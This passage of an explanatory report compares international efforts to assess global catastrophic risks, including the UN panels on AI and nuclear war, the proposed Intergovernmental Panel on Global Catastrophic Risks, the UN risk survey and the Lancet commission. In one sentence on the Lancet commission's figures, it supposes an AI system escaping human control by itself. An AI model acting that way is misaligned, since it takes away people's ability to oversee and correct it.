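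The resolution requires the panel to work "free from political influence" and to rely on scientific peer review. The members chose their own chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But any estimate of a nuclear war's effects must assume how many weapons each side would fire and at what targets, and governments keep those plans secret. States that don't take part in the work can later reject the panel's assumptions without revealing the correct ones.

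The panel had first met by October 2025, when Cetto reported on its progress to the Assembly's disarmament committee (*Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* describes a consultation with governments, scientists and international organisations at UN headquarters on 30 April 2026, during the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The assessment was still under way in November 2026, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) appeared. The Assembly is due to consider the final report in 2027.

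The panel's volunteer members have a tight schedule. The resolution provides for online meetings at least once a quarter, and for up to ten days of UN meeting facilities in each of 2025 and 2026. Because the panel has no guaranteed funding, it may not be able to commission much of the modelling its mandate allows.

### What is gained and lost without government approval

The AI panel published a report less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. The nuclear panel should take about two years, while a cycle of climate reports takes five to seven. Government approval explains only part of the difference, because the climate panel's reports are also far longer and the AI panel left most outside review until later. The AI panel could add a proper review by independent experts and still publish every year, without giving governments any control over the text.

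The AI panel could also include statements that governments would probably have disputed. Its members cite a study of 37 countries in which AI models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. They discuss the hacking abilities of an American product, Anthropic's Mythos. They also write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, which is close to a policy recommendation. At the climate panel, a passage on falling emissions ended up in a footnote because it seemed prescriptive.

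The members did not define a catastrophe or discuss extinction, even though no government delegate stopped them from doing so. As with the climate panel, the experts' own choices and the state of the research probably matter more here than political editing.

The panels give up the commitment that even reluctant governments make when they approve a climate summary. No government has accepted any sentence of the AI report, and according to its disclaimer, it does not represent the UN's views either. The United States can ignore it without consequence, although American companies build many of the systems it describes. The nuclear report will have the same problem, because most of the states that could start a nuclear war declined to request it. A majority of the Assembly may welcome the findings in 2027, but most of those states have no nuclear weapons.

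The loss is smaller than it looks for AI, at least for now, because there are no AI treaty talks like those on climate where governments could use a summary they had spent weeks arguing over. The loss is more serious for nuclear war, because reducing the danger depends on a handful of governments, and three of them voted against the study.

Another arrangement gives governments a role without control of the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had an advisory panel to which 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a representative. The independent experts who wrote the report kept full discretion over its content. Nominating an adviser is a much weaker commitment than approving the text, but it gives each government someone who has followed the work.

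Governments also have some control over the UN's AI panel because they appoint its members, whose terms end in February 2029, and can decline to renew its mandate or fund it. Members who want the panel to survive may consider this as they write, even though nobody edits their work. The nuclear panel is less exposed to this pressure because it has only one report to produce, but for the same reason it may no longer exist when critics respond or its estimates need updating.

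Some dangers are outside both panels' mandates. The AI panel is not allowed to consider military uses, so it left out autonomous weapons and any military risk from biological or chemical weapons. The nuclear panel studies the effects of a nuclear war and has no mandate to examine how one might start. If AI in a military warning or command system made nuclear war more likely, neither panel would be responsible for telling governments.

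## The proposed Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks

A single panel for every extreme risk could study dangers that fall between two narrower panels, such as AI in nuclear command systems. The most detailed plan for one is *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023), which economist R. Daniel Bressler and technology policy researcher Jeff Alstott wrote for the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risk. In February 2024, Bressler posted it as *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website used by many people who worry about these dangers.

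The new body would review published research, as the climate panel does, and would not conduct its own. It would differ from the panel in that it would recommend policies and could publish a text that some governments opposed.

### Which risks would qualify

Bressler and Alstott limit the panel to risks that could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. This is much narrower than the usual definition of "global catastrophic risk", which sets the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. They exclude even the Black Death, because civilisation survived in most of the world. They also exclude regional collapses such as the fall of the Roman Empire. The only past event they think might qualify is the eruption of Toba, a super-volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Some studies suggest that only a few thousand people survived it, though Bressler and Alstott acknowledge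 that the evidence is very uncertain.

A hazard would also need a direct mechanism that could lead to a global catastrophe. Poverty, inequality and poor health would therefore get no reports of their own, although authors could discuss them as sources of instability. It is not obvious whether disrupted trade and communications would count as a direct mechanism. Sundaram and Mani describe research on moderate volcanic eruptions near clusters of shipping lanes and submarine cables, where the worldwide damage would come from such disruption.

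A more basic difficulty with the rule is that nobody knows whether some of these hazards could end civilisation. Finding out would be one of the panel's main jobs, yet it would have to make a provisional judgement before it started. Bressler and Alstott's broad list of possible subjects includes nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, asteroids and super-volcanoes, but also biodiversity loss and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In practice, governments would decide which topics the panel covered, because each would need their approval.

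The panel's narrow scope would reduce overlap with existing bodies. A report on climate change, for example, would focus on whether warming could cause a collapse or make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, and would leave most of the subject to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Bressler and Alstott expect the panel to have two working groups, although its leaders could choose others. The first would write reports on specific risks. The second would cover questions that apply to many risks, such as how to forecast rare events, how failures spread from one system to another, how much weight to give future generations, and how to prepare for dangers nobody has identified yet.

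Every report from the first group would have the same structure, so governments could compare a report on asteroids with one on AI. Authors would explain what causes the risk, estimate its direct and indirect effects and their geographical extent, timing and likelihood, and discuss ways to avoid or reduce it. They would not have to reach a consensus, but would report where experts disagree and include outcomes that most experts think unlikely but that governments should still consider. The climate panel's critics have asked for more attention to such outcomes.

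### Who would run the panel

Each participating country would appoint one delegate to represent it diplomatically and scientifically in a Delegates Assembly. The Assembly would meet in full every five years to elect the panel's leaders and settle its plans. It would also hold shorter meetings every year and vote online between meetings.

An executive board of a chair and three vice-chairs would manage the panel. The vice-chairs would come from different academic disciplines, with at least one from a developing economy and one from a developed economy. Each working group would have its own five-person board, with at least two members from each kind of economy and at least three disciplines represented. The chair of that board would have no extra vote. The executive board would also appoint a chief review editor to lead a separate review team, so that the people who write a report would not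 control its review.

The panel's authors would be volunteers, but each working group would have five to ten full-time staff. Bressler and Alstott want the developed countries with seats on a group's board to pay for the staff. Since a board would have two or three members from such countries, two or three governments would pay the whole cost. Some might decline a seat to avoid paying, and others might expect influence in return. Bressler and Alstott argue that the total would be small, citing an annual budget of about $4.5 million for the climate panel. That panel now spends more than twice as much.

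The plan also lacks two safeguards that this subject needs. It has no rules on conflicts of interest, although report authors could come from industry and many AI experts work for the companies whose products they would assess. It has no procedure for handling dangerous information either. The panel would publish all its reviewers' comments, and a comment on a report about engineered pathogens could contain details that would help someone make one.

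### One report from topic to publication

If the board of the first working group wants a report on, for example, super-volcanic eruptions, it sends the topic to the delegates, who have one month to vote yes or no. The work goes ahead if at least 90% of the votes are in favour.

The board then chooses two people to lead the task force that will write the report. One must be a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist, and one must come from a developing economy and the other from a developed one. For example, a volcanologist from Indonesia might work with an economist from Canada. The two leaders recruit the other authors, with the board's consent. The chief review editor appoints a review monitor, an expert on volcanoes, to run the review and settle disputes between authors and reviewers.

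The task force has about a year to produce a first draft and funding for two to four in-person meetings. Outside experts then spend several months criticising the draft. The authors can suggest reviewers, but the monitor selects them. The authors must respond to the comments, which they receive without the reviewers' names.

The authors then write a second draft, and the two leaders add a technical summary and a summary for policymakers. The summary for policymakers contains the recommendations, which might include a worldwide alert system for volcanoes or larger emergency food stocks. Every author can suggest recommendations, including measures no government has tried, but the leaders decide which to include.

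Outside experts then check the new material, and delegates have two months to comment on the report and both summaries. The authors must consider these comments but do not have to answer them. Delegates also hold a trial vote on each recommendation. If only 68% support larger food stocks, for example, the authors could reword that proposal before the final vote.

In that final vote, delegates endorse the full report as a whole, the technical summary section by section, and the summary for policymakers line by line. Each of these requires 90% approval.

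Three years into each five-year cycle, the working group boards would also start drafting a summary of all their recent reports. Delegates would vote on it at the fourth annual meeting, without another round of expert review. Bressler and Alstott expect these summaries to be the panel's most widely read documents, but a report finished in the fifth year would presumably have to wait for the next summary.

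### The 90% rule in numbers

Because the climate panel works by consensus, a single determined government can hold up a text. Bressler and Alstott want broad support without giving every country that power. In their proposal, the number of objectors needed to block a text depends on how many countries vote.

| Countries voting | Approvals needed | Objections that block |
|---|---|---|
| 193 | 174 | 20 |
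| 120 | 108 | 13 |
| 60 | 54 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

If all 193 UN members voted, 174 would have to approve to reach 90%, and 20 could block. If only 60 voted, 54 would have to approve and 7 could block. With nine voters or fewer, approval would have to be unanimous. Bressler and Alstott set no minimum turnout.

Turnout could therefore decide the most sensitive votes. The nine nuclear-armed states could not remove a line about nuclear war if every country voted, but they could if fewer than 90 did. Delegates would have to vote on topics, recommendations and many separate lines, often by remote ballot, and some governments would struggle to keep up. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* describes a 2025 climate panel session that ran more than 30 hours late. Many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries had to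 leave before the final decisions. Online voting would spare them the journey, but their ministries would still need staff to read the drafts.

It is also unclear what the 90% is a percentage of. In the vote on topics, a delegate who misses the deadline counts neither for nor against. Bressler and Alstott do not repeat this rule for the final vote, where each part of the text needs "90% endorsement from Delegates". The choice of denominator can decide whether a text passes. The General Assembly's vote on the nuclear war panel was 136 in favour and 3 against, with 29 abstentions. The share in favour was 98% of the votes for or against, 81% if abstentions are included, and 70% of all UN members, so only the first would meet a 90% threshold.

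Even so, the rule would weaken small groups of objectors. China, Saudi Arabia and India got a passage in the climate panel's 2021 summary moved to a footnote. Under the 90% rule, the three countries could have blocked the passage only if fewer than 30 countries had voted.

But consensus gives governments a reason to bargain, as they did over that summary's opening sentence. Under Bressler and Alstott's plan, governments could suggest changes during the two-month comment period but would then vote yes or no, possibly without meeting. Bressler and Alstott do not explain what would happen to a line that failed. It would apparently be dropped from the five-year summaries, but the wording for individual reports could mean that every line must pass before the panel can publish anything.

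### Whether the panel would be quick

Bressler and Alstott call the structure "nimble" because each report could appear when it was ready, while the climate panel's main reports come out in cycles of several years. The stages they give times for add up to roughly a year and a half. They give no times for recruiting authors, writing the second draft or holding the final vote, so each report would probably take at least two years. That is much faster than a climate assessment and about as fast as the UN's nuclear war panel.

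Line-by-line endorsement would not necessarily slow the panel down much. Governments went through the summary of the climate panel's synthesis report this way in March 2023. The summary was 36 pages long, drawn from a 95-page report (Bose and Bomzan, 2023, *Contentious issues during IPCC’s Synthesis Report approval*). The talks took a week and ended two full days late, after delegates had worked around the clock (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023, *58th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). But a week is a tiny part of an assessment cycle. Most of the cycle goes into planning, writing and reviewing very long reports, and a panel that published shorter reports on single subjects could save much of that time.

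The policy recommendations are a more serious obstacle. A government might accept that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests worldwide, yet reject a recommendation to reduce its nuclear arsenal. Bressler and Alstott say that scientific findings would face a lower bar than recommendations. Both would need 90% of the vote, but delegates would vote on the findings as a whole and on the recommendations line by line. The recommendations most likely to pass would be cheap to carry out, vague or aimed at nobody in particular.

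In the forum discussion, Bressler partly agreed. He thought the panel's findings might be more cautious than a single country's, as he believes the climate panel's are, but said they would at least show which policies were acceptable around the world. That would be useful, but it is a more modest aim than advising governments on how to prevent human extinction.

Even two years is a long delay for a report on AI. At the rate of progress the UN's AI panel reported, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete would grow more than tenfold between the vote on a topic and the report's publication. The same delay would hardly matter for super-volcanoes, which change very slowly. The proposed panel could write short annual updates on fast-moving subjects, but Bressler and Alstott do not propose a quicker procedure for them, and a 90% vote on every line would be hard to complete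 quickly.

### Would it inherit the climate panel's opponents?

One commenter on the forum post also argued that a panel modelled on the climate one could make catastrophic risk a partisan subject, as climate change already is in the United States. The climate panel gained its influence when governments were keen to cooperate, the commenter wrote, and it still did not change climate policy very much. Rivalry between great powers has since grown, and many voters resent international institutions. Advice from a global body of experts might turn those voters against the measures it recommended, such as limits on AI development. The commenter preferred to present these risks as national issues.

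Bressler replied that the climate panel had been a target of polarisation and had done little to cause it. He argued that opponents of climate action would have fought just as hard without the panel. He thought it had made the basic science harder to deny, and said that many speakers who oppose climate policies take care to agree with its main findings. He added that national and international reports could support each other, since American scientists often work on both the climate panel's reports and their own country's National Climate Assessment. He also cited IPBES, the newer biodiversity panel, which to his knowledge nobody had credibly accused of polarising its subject. The commenter answered that almost no one in the United States cares about biodiversity as a national issue, so it could not become polarised.

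The commenter also clarified that the objection was about what an international panel represents to hostile voters, regardless of what it does, and about new issues whose politics are not yet fixed. Bressler's argument that climate politics would have been just as bitter without the panel does not fully answer this objection.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The list in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes both the climate panel and IPBES, so Bressler can no longer cite IPBES as a panel that escaped political hostility. If the commenter meant that a panel on an obscure subject would be safe, that was also wrong.

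The list is weak evidence about scientific panels in particular, because it also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories. The stated reasons for withdrawing are more informative. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), many of these bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". A panel that recommended policies to the whole world on the gravest dangers would be easy to criticize on the same grounds.

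*How to save the world* (Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from a network of young European specialists, says that significant parts of the public in different countries tend to believe that global threats are fabricated to justify power grabs. The belief came up repeatedly in the network's discussions, but the handbook gives no survey figures for it.

So the commenter was probably right that such a panel would attract hostility, at least from the present American government. Neither side offered good evidence on the commenter's more important claim, that this hostility would spread to the risks themselves and make people less willing to act on them. Climate change cannot settle it, because nobody can observe how voters would have reacted to the same science without an international panel. Bressler's evidence is mostly about people who argue over policy in public, while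 the commenter was worried about ordinary voters. The panel could have helped its cause with the first group and harmed it with the second.

A national approach does not reliably avoid the problem either. In April 2025 the American government dismissed the volunteers writing the next National Climate Assessment, the report that Bressler had given as a model. But Congress had passed a law in 2022 that requires the government to assess global catastrophic risks. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), an American review, thanks Alstott for putting its researchers in touch with other scholars. National work on these risks has gone further than the proposal for an international panel, at least in the United States.

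### Similar proposals

Few other people have suggested an international scientific body for catastrophic risks in general, and none of the other proposals described here is as detailed as this one. The closest, *What Happens When a Cascade of Crises Collide?*, published in the *New York Times* in November 2022, calls for a worldwide consortium of research institutes, each funded by its own government. Thomas Homer-Dixon, who directs the Cascade Institute in Canada, wrote it with Johan Rockström, a director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany.

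Homer-Dixon, Renn and Rockström set out the technical case in *A call for an international research program on the risk*. They observe that specialists usually study one risk at a time. Experts on the economics of climate change, for example, know something about how warming increases inequality, but pay almost no attention to whether inequality and political extremism make it harder to cut emissions. The consortium would search for such loops, in which two problems make each other worse. It would also study whether hidden connections could cause several crises to become acute at nearly the same time. They fear a "polycrisis", in which connected failures of natural and social systems permanently damage humanity's prospects.

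The consortium would do original research, which is an advantage where little published work exists. It would report regularly to the participating governments and the public, and Homer-Dixon and Rockström do not ask governments to approve its findings. Their list of risks includes financial instability, inequality and extremism, which Bressler and Alstott would treat only as background, but leaves out AI, asteroids and volcanoes. The two bodies could work together, since the consortium would produce the kind of study that the second working group would need.

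Other suggestions are looser. The essay *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* describes a hypothetical institution for "existential security" that is highly skilled at forecasting and trusted by many nations, and says it might learn from the climate panel's openness. Two research groups, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, have tried to build a network of policymakers and academics that, unlike the climate panel, does not have countries as members.

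Existing panels could also be asked to study the worst cases in their own fields. Luke Kemp's group requested a special climate report of this kind, as Borenstein (2022) reported for the Associated Press in *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*. This approach needs no new institution, but a climate panel would have no reason to compare warming with an engineered pandemic.

### Creation and government support

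Bressler and Alstott want the General Assembly to create the panel by resolution, as one of its subsidiary organs. They think this is achievable because the Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote, including the one that endorsed the climate panel in 1988. The UN's AI panel is a better precedent, because the Assembly itself created it in 2025 without a vote, whereas two other UN bodies had already set up the climate panel when the Assembly endorsed it.

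After a resolution, countries would have to appoint delegates, who would elect the executive board. The board would draft a plan and rules, and the delegates would vote on them and elect the working group boards. Only then could anyone propose a topic, so the first report might appear three years or more after the resolution.

As of December 2026, no government appears to have taken up the plan. When asked on the forum how researchers could get involved, Bressler said it was just a proposal and that he knew of nobody working to implement it. The plan has received a little attention elsewhere, including a brief notice in the French foresight journal Futuribles. In 2025 the European Leadership Network, which published Kinninmont and colleagues' handbook, still found treaties and bodies for individual risks but no body for existential threats as a whole.

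Since Bressler and Alstott made their proposal, the UN has created separate panels on two of the eight hazards they suggested for the first working group, AI and nuclear weapons. States that have just agreed to these may see little need for a third panel that would review the same research, although they might be more interested in its work on how the hazards interact. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the nuclear panel and sought votes for it, but no state has done the same for the panel on all catastrophic risks.

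## Reports that already compare the world's gravest risks

Governments already receive comparisons of very different dangers, although no single panel covers them all. The United Nations and a commission set up by the British medical journal *The Lancet* each published one in autumn 2026. The UN asked 1,300 people to rate 28 risks, and inaction on climate change came first. The Lancet's commission estimated how much healthy life people could lose to each threat by 2100. Obesity had the largest total, although the commission put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI in a category above everything else. The rankings differ largely because the UN collected ratings while the commission estimated health losses.

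### How the UN survey works

Secretary-General Guterres proposed a regular Global Risk Report in 2021 as part of a wider plan for the UN. For the second edition, published on 15 September 2026, the UN surveyed people from governments, business, universities, civil society and international organisations in 155 countries. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), they assessed how likely and how severe each risk is, how soon it might materialise, how ready multilateral institutions are to handle it, and what helps or blocks a response.

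The first edition used 1,111 responses from 136 countries (United Nations, 2024). Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and how severe the effects would be, then chose the period in which they expected the harm. Each respondent assessed preparedness for only five of the 28 risks, chosen at random, by rating how well international institutions could spot each one early, make it less likely, and limit the damage.

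The UN combined likelihood and severity into a score for "importance". In 2024 the scores ranged from 37.2 for inaction on climate change to 23.4 for events in space, so the UN presumably multiplied the two ratings, which would give a maximum of 49.

This method favours familiar and likely dangers. Suppose one risk is almost certain to kill a million people, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing four billion. On average, the second would cause 40 times as many deaths. But a respondent might reasonably give the first a 7 for likelihood and a 5 for severity, for a score of 35, and the second a 2 and a 7, for a score of 14. A seven-point scale can't reflect how much worse the end of civilisation would be than a very bad decade. In the 2024 ranking, large-scale pollution came second, weapons of mass destruction came 16th, and events in space, which include solar storms and asteroid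 impacts, came last.

The definitions matter too. "Climate change inaction" is a policy failure, and 70% of respondents in 2024 thought it was already harming much of humanity, so few could have considered it unlikely. The UN also listed "new pandemic" and "biorisks" as separate risks, although its definition of biorisks includes natural disease outbreaks.

### What changed between the two editions

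In 2026, 36% of respondents expected large-scale war within a year and 76% within seven years. War rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon each risk might arrive. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by allAfrica, reports this rise and puts war at the top of the experts' "list of fears". However, inaction on climate change still ranks first in importance, and war could not have risen 16 places in that ranking because it was already tenth in 2024.

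The perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk. They ranked among the top ten risks in three of the seven regions in 2024 and in none in 2026. The UN attributes this to attention having moved on in the six years since Covid-19 began. There is no obvious reason to think the danger itself has shrunk, especially as the UN's own AI panel had just warned that AI makes engineered pathogens easier to produce. Several environmental risks also dropped, and according to allAfrica, the survey warns that these have become less visible but not less dangerous, and that issues which lose attention often lose funding.

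Concern rose sharply about AI and other new technologies, and about the power they give to those who control them. Respondents thought multilateral institutions were least ready for technological risks. Of 28 risks, AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th for preparedness, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th.

The general result is believable because technological risks also scored poorly in 2024, but the exact ranks mean little. In the first edition, 22 of the 28 preparedness scores were between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 7. Each person rated only five risks, so each score came from about 200 people. A small change in who answered could have moved a risk several places.

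The map of connections between risks is also less informative than it looks, because respondents appear to have linked almost every risk to almost every other. The UN counted 705 links among 28 risks in 2026, out of a possible 756 if each link has a direction. The strongest link was between geopolitical tension and large-scale war, as in 2024.

### Why the survey does not give probabilities

The 36% figure is the share of respondents who said they expected a war, not the chance of one. The survey would presumably have recorded 0% if every respondent had put the chance at 40%, and 100% if they had all put it at 60%.

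The event is also loosely defined. The UN's definition of a large-scale war includes wars within a single country, and the question was when the effects would reach a large portion of humanity. Someone who expected a regional war to raise food prices worldwide could have answered "within a year". The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how likely a world war or a nuclear war is.

The respondents were also not a random sample. In 2024, 46% came from Europe and North America, while only 27 people came from Oceania. The UN sought businesses through its own corporate network and campaign groups among those it had accredited, and it also surveyed its own staff. Such people may be unusually inclined to believe that joint action by governments works best, as respondents concluded in both editions.

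The UN acknowledges much of this. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) quotes its statement that the rankings "measure perceptions of risk". The UN measures perceptions because they affect which policies people will support, and a survey is a sensible tool for that purpose. But its ranking cannot be checked against others of the same type. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), for instance, asks about severity over one, two and ten years, so a danger that respondents expect in the 2040s would barely affect its ranking.

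### How the Lancet's commission measured health threats

*The Lancet* announced its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. The chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle. According to IHME (2022), the members would include leaders of public health institutions and youth representatives. Down To Earth's *Lancet’s new commission aims to tackle potential public health threats* said the commission's recommendations were due in 2024, but they appeared in October 2026.

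The commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the researchers modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one between 2025 and 2100. The difference in DALYs between the two is the loss that policy could still prevent, as the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains.

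Obesity has a difference of 23.1 billion DALYs. Covid-19 cost about half a billion, so the gap between a good and a bad future for obesity is equivalent to about 46 such pandemics. Low educational attainment and income inequality come next. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists twelve more threats that pass the commission's threshold of one billion DALYs:

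- air pollution, climate change and naturally occurring pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance, high blood pressure, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
- smoking, high alcohol use and childhood malnutrition
- conventional armed conflict and the collapse of international health aid

The commission placed two threats above these 15, and it thinks both could cause human extinction by 2100. One is a nuclear war followed by famine, and the other is the malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons.

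Obesity and nuclear war are on the same list because the commission defined a threat as any large cause of future health loss that policy can change. Kanem called this definition "deliberately inclusive". The definition makes sense for a health ministry, which has to divide one budget between clinics and emergency stocks. A condition that takes a few healthy years from each of several billion people causes an enormous total loss over 75 years, even though it could never bring down a civilisation.

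### Counting extinction in healthy years

A rough calculation shows that the measure works badly for the worst outcomes. If eight billion people died and each lost 40 healthy years, the total would be 320 billion DALYs. A 3% chance of this would give an expected loss of 9.6 billion, well below the figure for obesity, and a 0.4% chance would give 1.3 billion, barely above the commission's threshold. Because the commission put the two extinction threats in a separate category, it did not have to rank them below obesity, low educational attainment or smoking.

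The calculation leaves out all future generations, because people who are never born lose no healthy years. Dockrill also reports that better education reduces the projected burden partly by slowing population growth. Fewer people means less illness to count, which is reasonable for planning hospitals but a strange way to judge a risk of human extinction.

The commission took its figures for extinction caused by AI from a 2022 tournament, Anderson reports in *Is The World Ending?* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 subject experts about catastrophes before 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.4% and the AI specialists 3%.

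These estimates were already four years old when the commission published them, and AI had advanced a great deal since. They also seem to cover extinction by AI in general, whereas the commission's category is malicious use, which would exclude an AI system that escaped human control by itself. The sevenfold gap between the two groups is hard to resolve, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose outcomes became known, and nobody will be able to score this forecast in time to learn from it.

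Anderson compares the figures with more recent ones from the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, though that need not mean extinction. These are personal opinions and no more reliable than the tournament's forecasts, but a reader of the commission's report should know that some well-informed people are far more worried than the tournament's forecasters were.

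### What the commission left out

The commission omitted asteroids and super-volcanoes because it thought them too unlikely to matter before 2100. Rhodes and Kemp use a figure of one super-volcanic eruption in about 17,000 years, which implies a chance of about 0.4% before 2100, the same as the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI. Omitting super-volcanoes still follows from the commission's method, because most people would probably survive an eruption. If an eruption killed a tenth of humanity, the expected loss would be around 0.14 billion DALYs, far below the threshold. The commission's list includes high blood pressure but can exclude an event that meets the usual definition of a global catastrophe.

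The commission also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, against which people might have little immunity. The commission thought it was too early to put numbers on the danger. The cut-off date excludes other outcomes. For example, Cribb (2026) points out in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* that climate breakdown could become an extinction risk in later centuries.

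The table shows how the two methods treat the same dangers.

| | UN survey | Lancet Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the ranking | Opinions on likelihood and severity by 2050 | Healthy years between a best and a worst future, 2025 to 2100 |
| Climate change | First in importance, as "inaction" | One of 15 major threats |
| Nuclear war | Weapons of mass destruction 16th in 2024 | Could cause extinction |
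| AI | 17th in 2024; concern rose sharply by 2026 | Could cause extinction, through malicious use |
| Pandemics | Largest fall in importance in 2026 | Natural pandemics a major threat; AI-built weapons could cause extinction |
| Asteroids | Part of the lowest-ranked category in 2024 | Left out as too unlikely |
| Obesity | Not among the 28 risks | Largest preventable loss |

### What a standing panel would add

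No government has committed to either ranking. UN officials approved the survey's list of 28 risks, and only 83 of the 2024 respondents represented member states. *The Lancet* set up its own commission. Bressler and Alstott's proposed panel, by contrast, would have governments' endorsement and would report where experts disagree. The UN survey shows that respondents worry more about AI than they did in 2024, but not which dangers they have in mind or whether they are right.

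The lack of such a panel probably matters little for the ranking itself. Whether a small chance of extinction is worse than billions of years of poor health is mostly a question of values, and delegates could not settle it by reviewing more studies. They would also have a stake in the answer, since their country's priority for funding might depend on it. Bressler and Alstott's plan to leave the comparison to governments seems wiser than publishing a single list.

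The lack of up-to-date estimates is a bigger problem, but solving it doesn't require a panel of governments. The Forecasting Research Institute could repeat its tournament every year, and a vote by 193 states would not make the result more accurate. The commission proposes a "Monitor of 21st Century Global Threats to Health" to track the threats continuously. But if the monitor kept the same measure and threshold, it would still miss hazards that are rare or too new to quantify.

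The UN respondents' ratings are also a reason to doubt that more assessment is the most urgent need. In 2024 they rated international institutions at 4.7 out of 7 for identifying risks, but only 4.1 for both reducing them and limiting the damage. Hürriyet Daily News reports the same pattern in 2026. A scientific panel would mainly improve identification, which respondents already think works best. AI was an exception in 2024, with 4.2 for identification and almost the same for reducing risks and limiting damage, but the UN has since created a panel on AI.

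A general panel could contribute most by studying how the risks are connected. The UN has asked people which risks they think are linked, but has not tested whether those links exist. The Lancet's commission stresses that the threats it studied are interconnected, but it calculated a total for each one separately, so the totals overlap and cannot be added together. Neither has estimated, for example, how much a nuclear war would raise the chance of a pandemic among the survivors.

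## Proposals for a UN office or envoy

Some proposals would give someone inside the UN the job of getting governments and agencies to act on these risks, rather than telling governments how serious the risks are, as a scientific panel would. Since 2013, UN officials and outside researchers have suggested a High Commissioner, an office and an envoy. As of late 2026, the UN appears to have none of them.

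### The High Commissioner of 2013

In 2013, a year after the push for an ombudsman failed at Rio+20, the Secretary-General's office published a report on solidarity between generations that considered a High Commissioner for Future Generations instead. According to the Global Priorities Project, the commissioner would have drawn attention to the needs of people not yet born and to what people alive now could do to protect them. The UN's existing High Commissioners do something similar for human rights and refugees, though this post might have been smaller.

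By 2017 attempts to create the post had stalled. The Global Priorities Project does not say why, but it points out that people today affect future generations largely through the environment, education and culture, and that the UN already has an environment programme and an agency for education and culture, UNESCO. A government that wanted to save money could therefore say it was already paying for the work. This argument is weaker for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which neither agency handles, but the post was never meant to be mainly about those.

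High Commissioner posts also take a long time to create. The General Assembly established the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights only in 1993, more than forty years after governments first discussed it.

### Five options in 2017

With funding from Finland's foreign ministry and help from more than 50 researchers and policymakers, the Global Priorities Project narrowed a list of over 100 proposals for lowering existential risk to three. One was to build international attention to the subject, and the project suggested five ways to do this, of which the first three would use existing institutions and the last two might need new ones.

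| Option | What it would involve | Drawback the project saw |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or declaration | A UN resolution that acknowledges the possibility of human extinction | Most states would carry on as before |
| Reports | Studies by universities, governments or UN bodies | Many reports lead to no action |
| Training | For example, a one-day course for diplomats and security officials | Little change in behaviour unless it relates to their daily work |
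| Representation of future generations | A UN High Commissioner, or national ministers, committees and commissioners | A weak representative is easy to ignore, and may concentrate on other issues |
| UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction | A team that coordinates work across UN agencies | The same weakness, plus disputes over territory and money |

The project thought the General Assembly was probably the right place for a declaration, because all member states would hear the discussion. It was less sure about the Security Council, whose responsibility for "peace and security" may not extend to the survival of humanity. It expected a declaration to have little direct effect, but thought negotiating one would teach many officials about the subject and that later negotiators could cite the text.

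It also considered making it a crime against humanity to recklessly create a serious risk of extinction, but advised against pursuing this for now. Governments would have to amend the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Several powerful states have never joined that treaty, so the law might not apply to the people who take the greatest risks.

The office would start as a small team inside an existing body. The project suggested the UN's disaster risk office or its humanitarian coordination office, although both concentrate on disasters that happen regularly. The team would support research and put researchers in touch with the parts of the UN that deal with states engaged in dangerous activities. If a new danger appeared suddenly, it would alert the rest of the UN. It could become a separate office once it had shown its value, or if new technologies made the risks much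 greater. It would need steady funding and would have to assure other agencies that the money would not come from their budgets. It might also need a member state to champion it.

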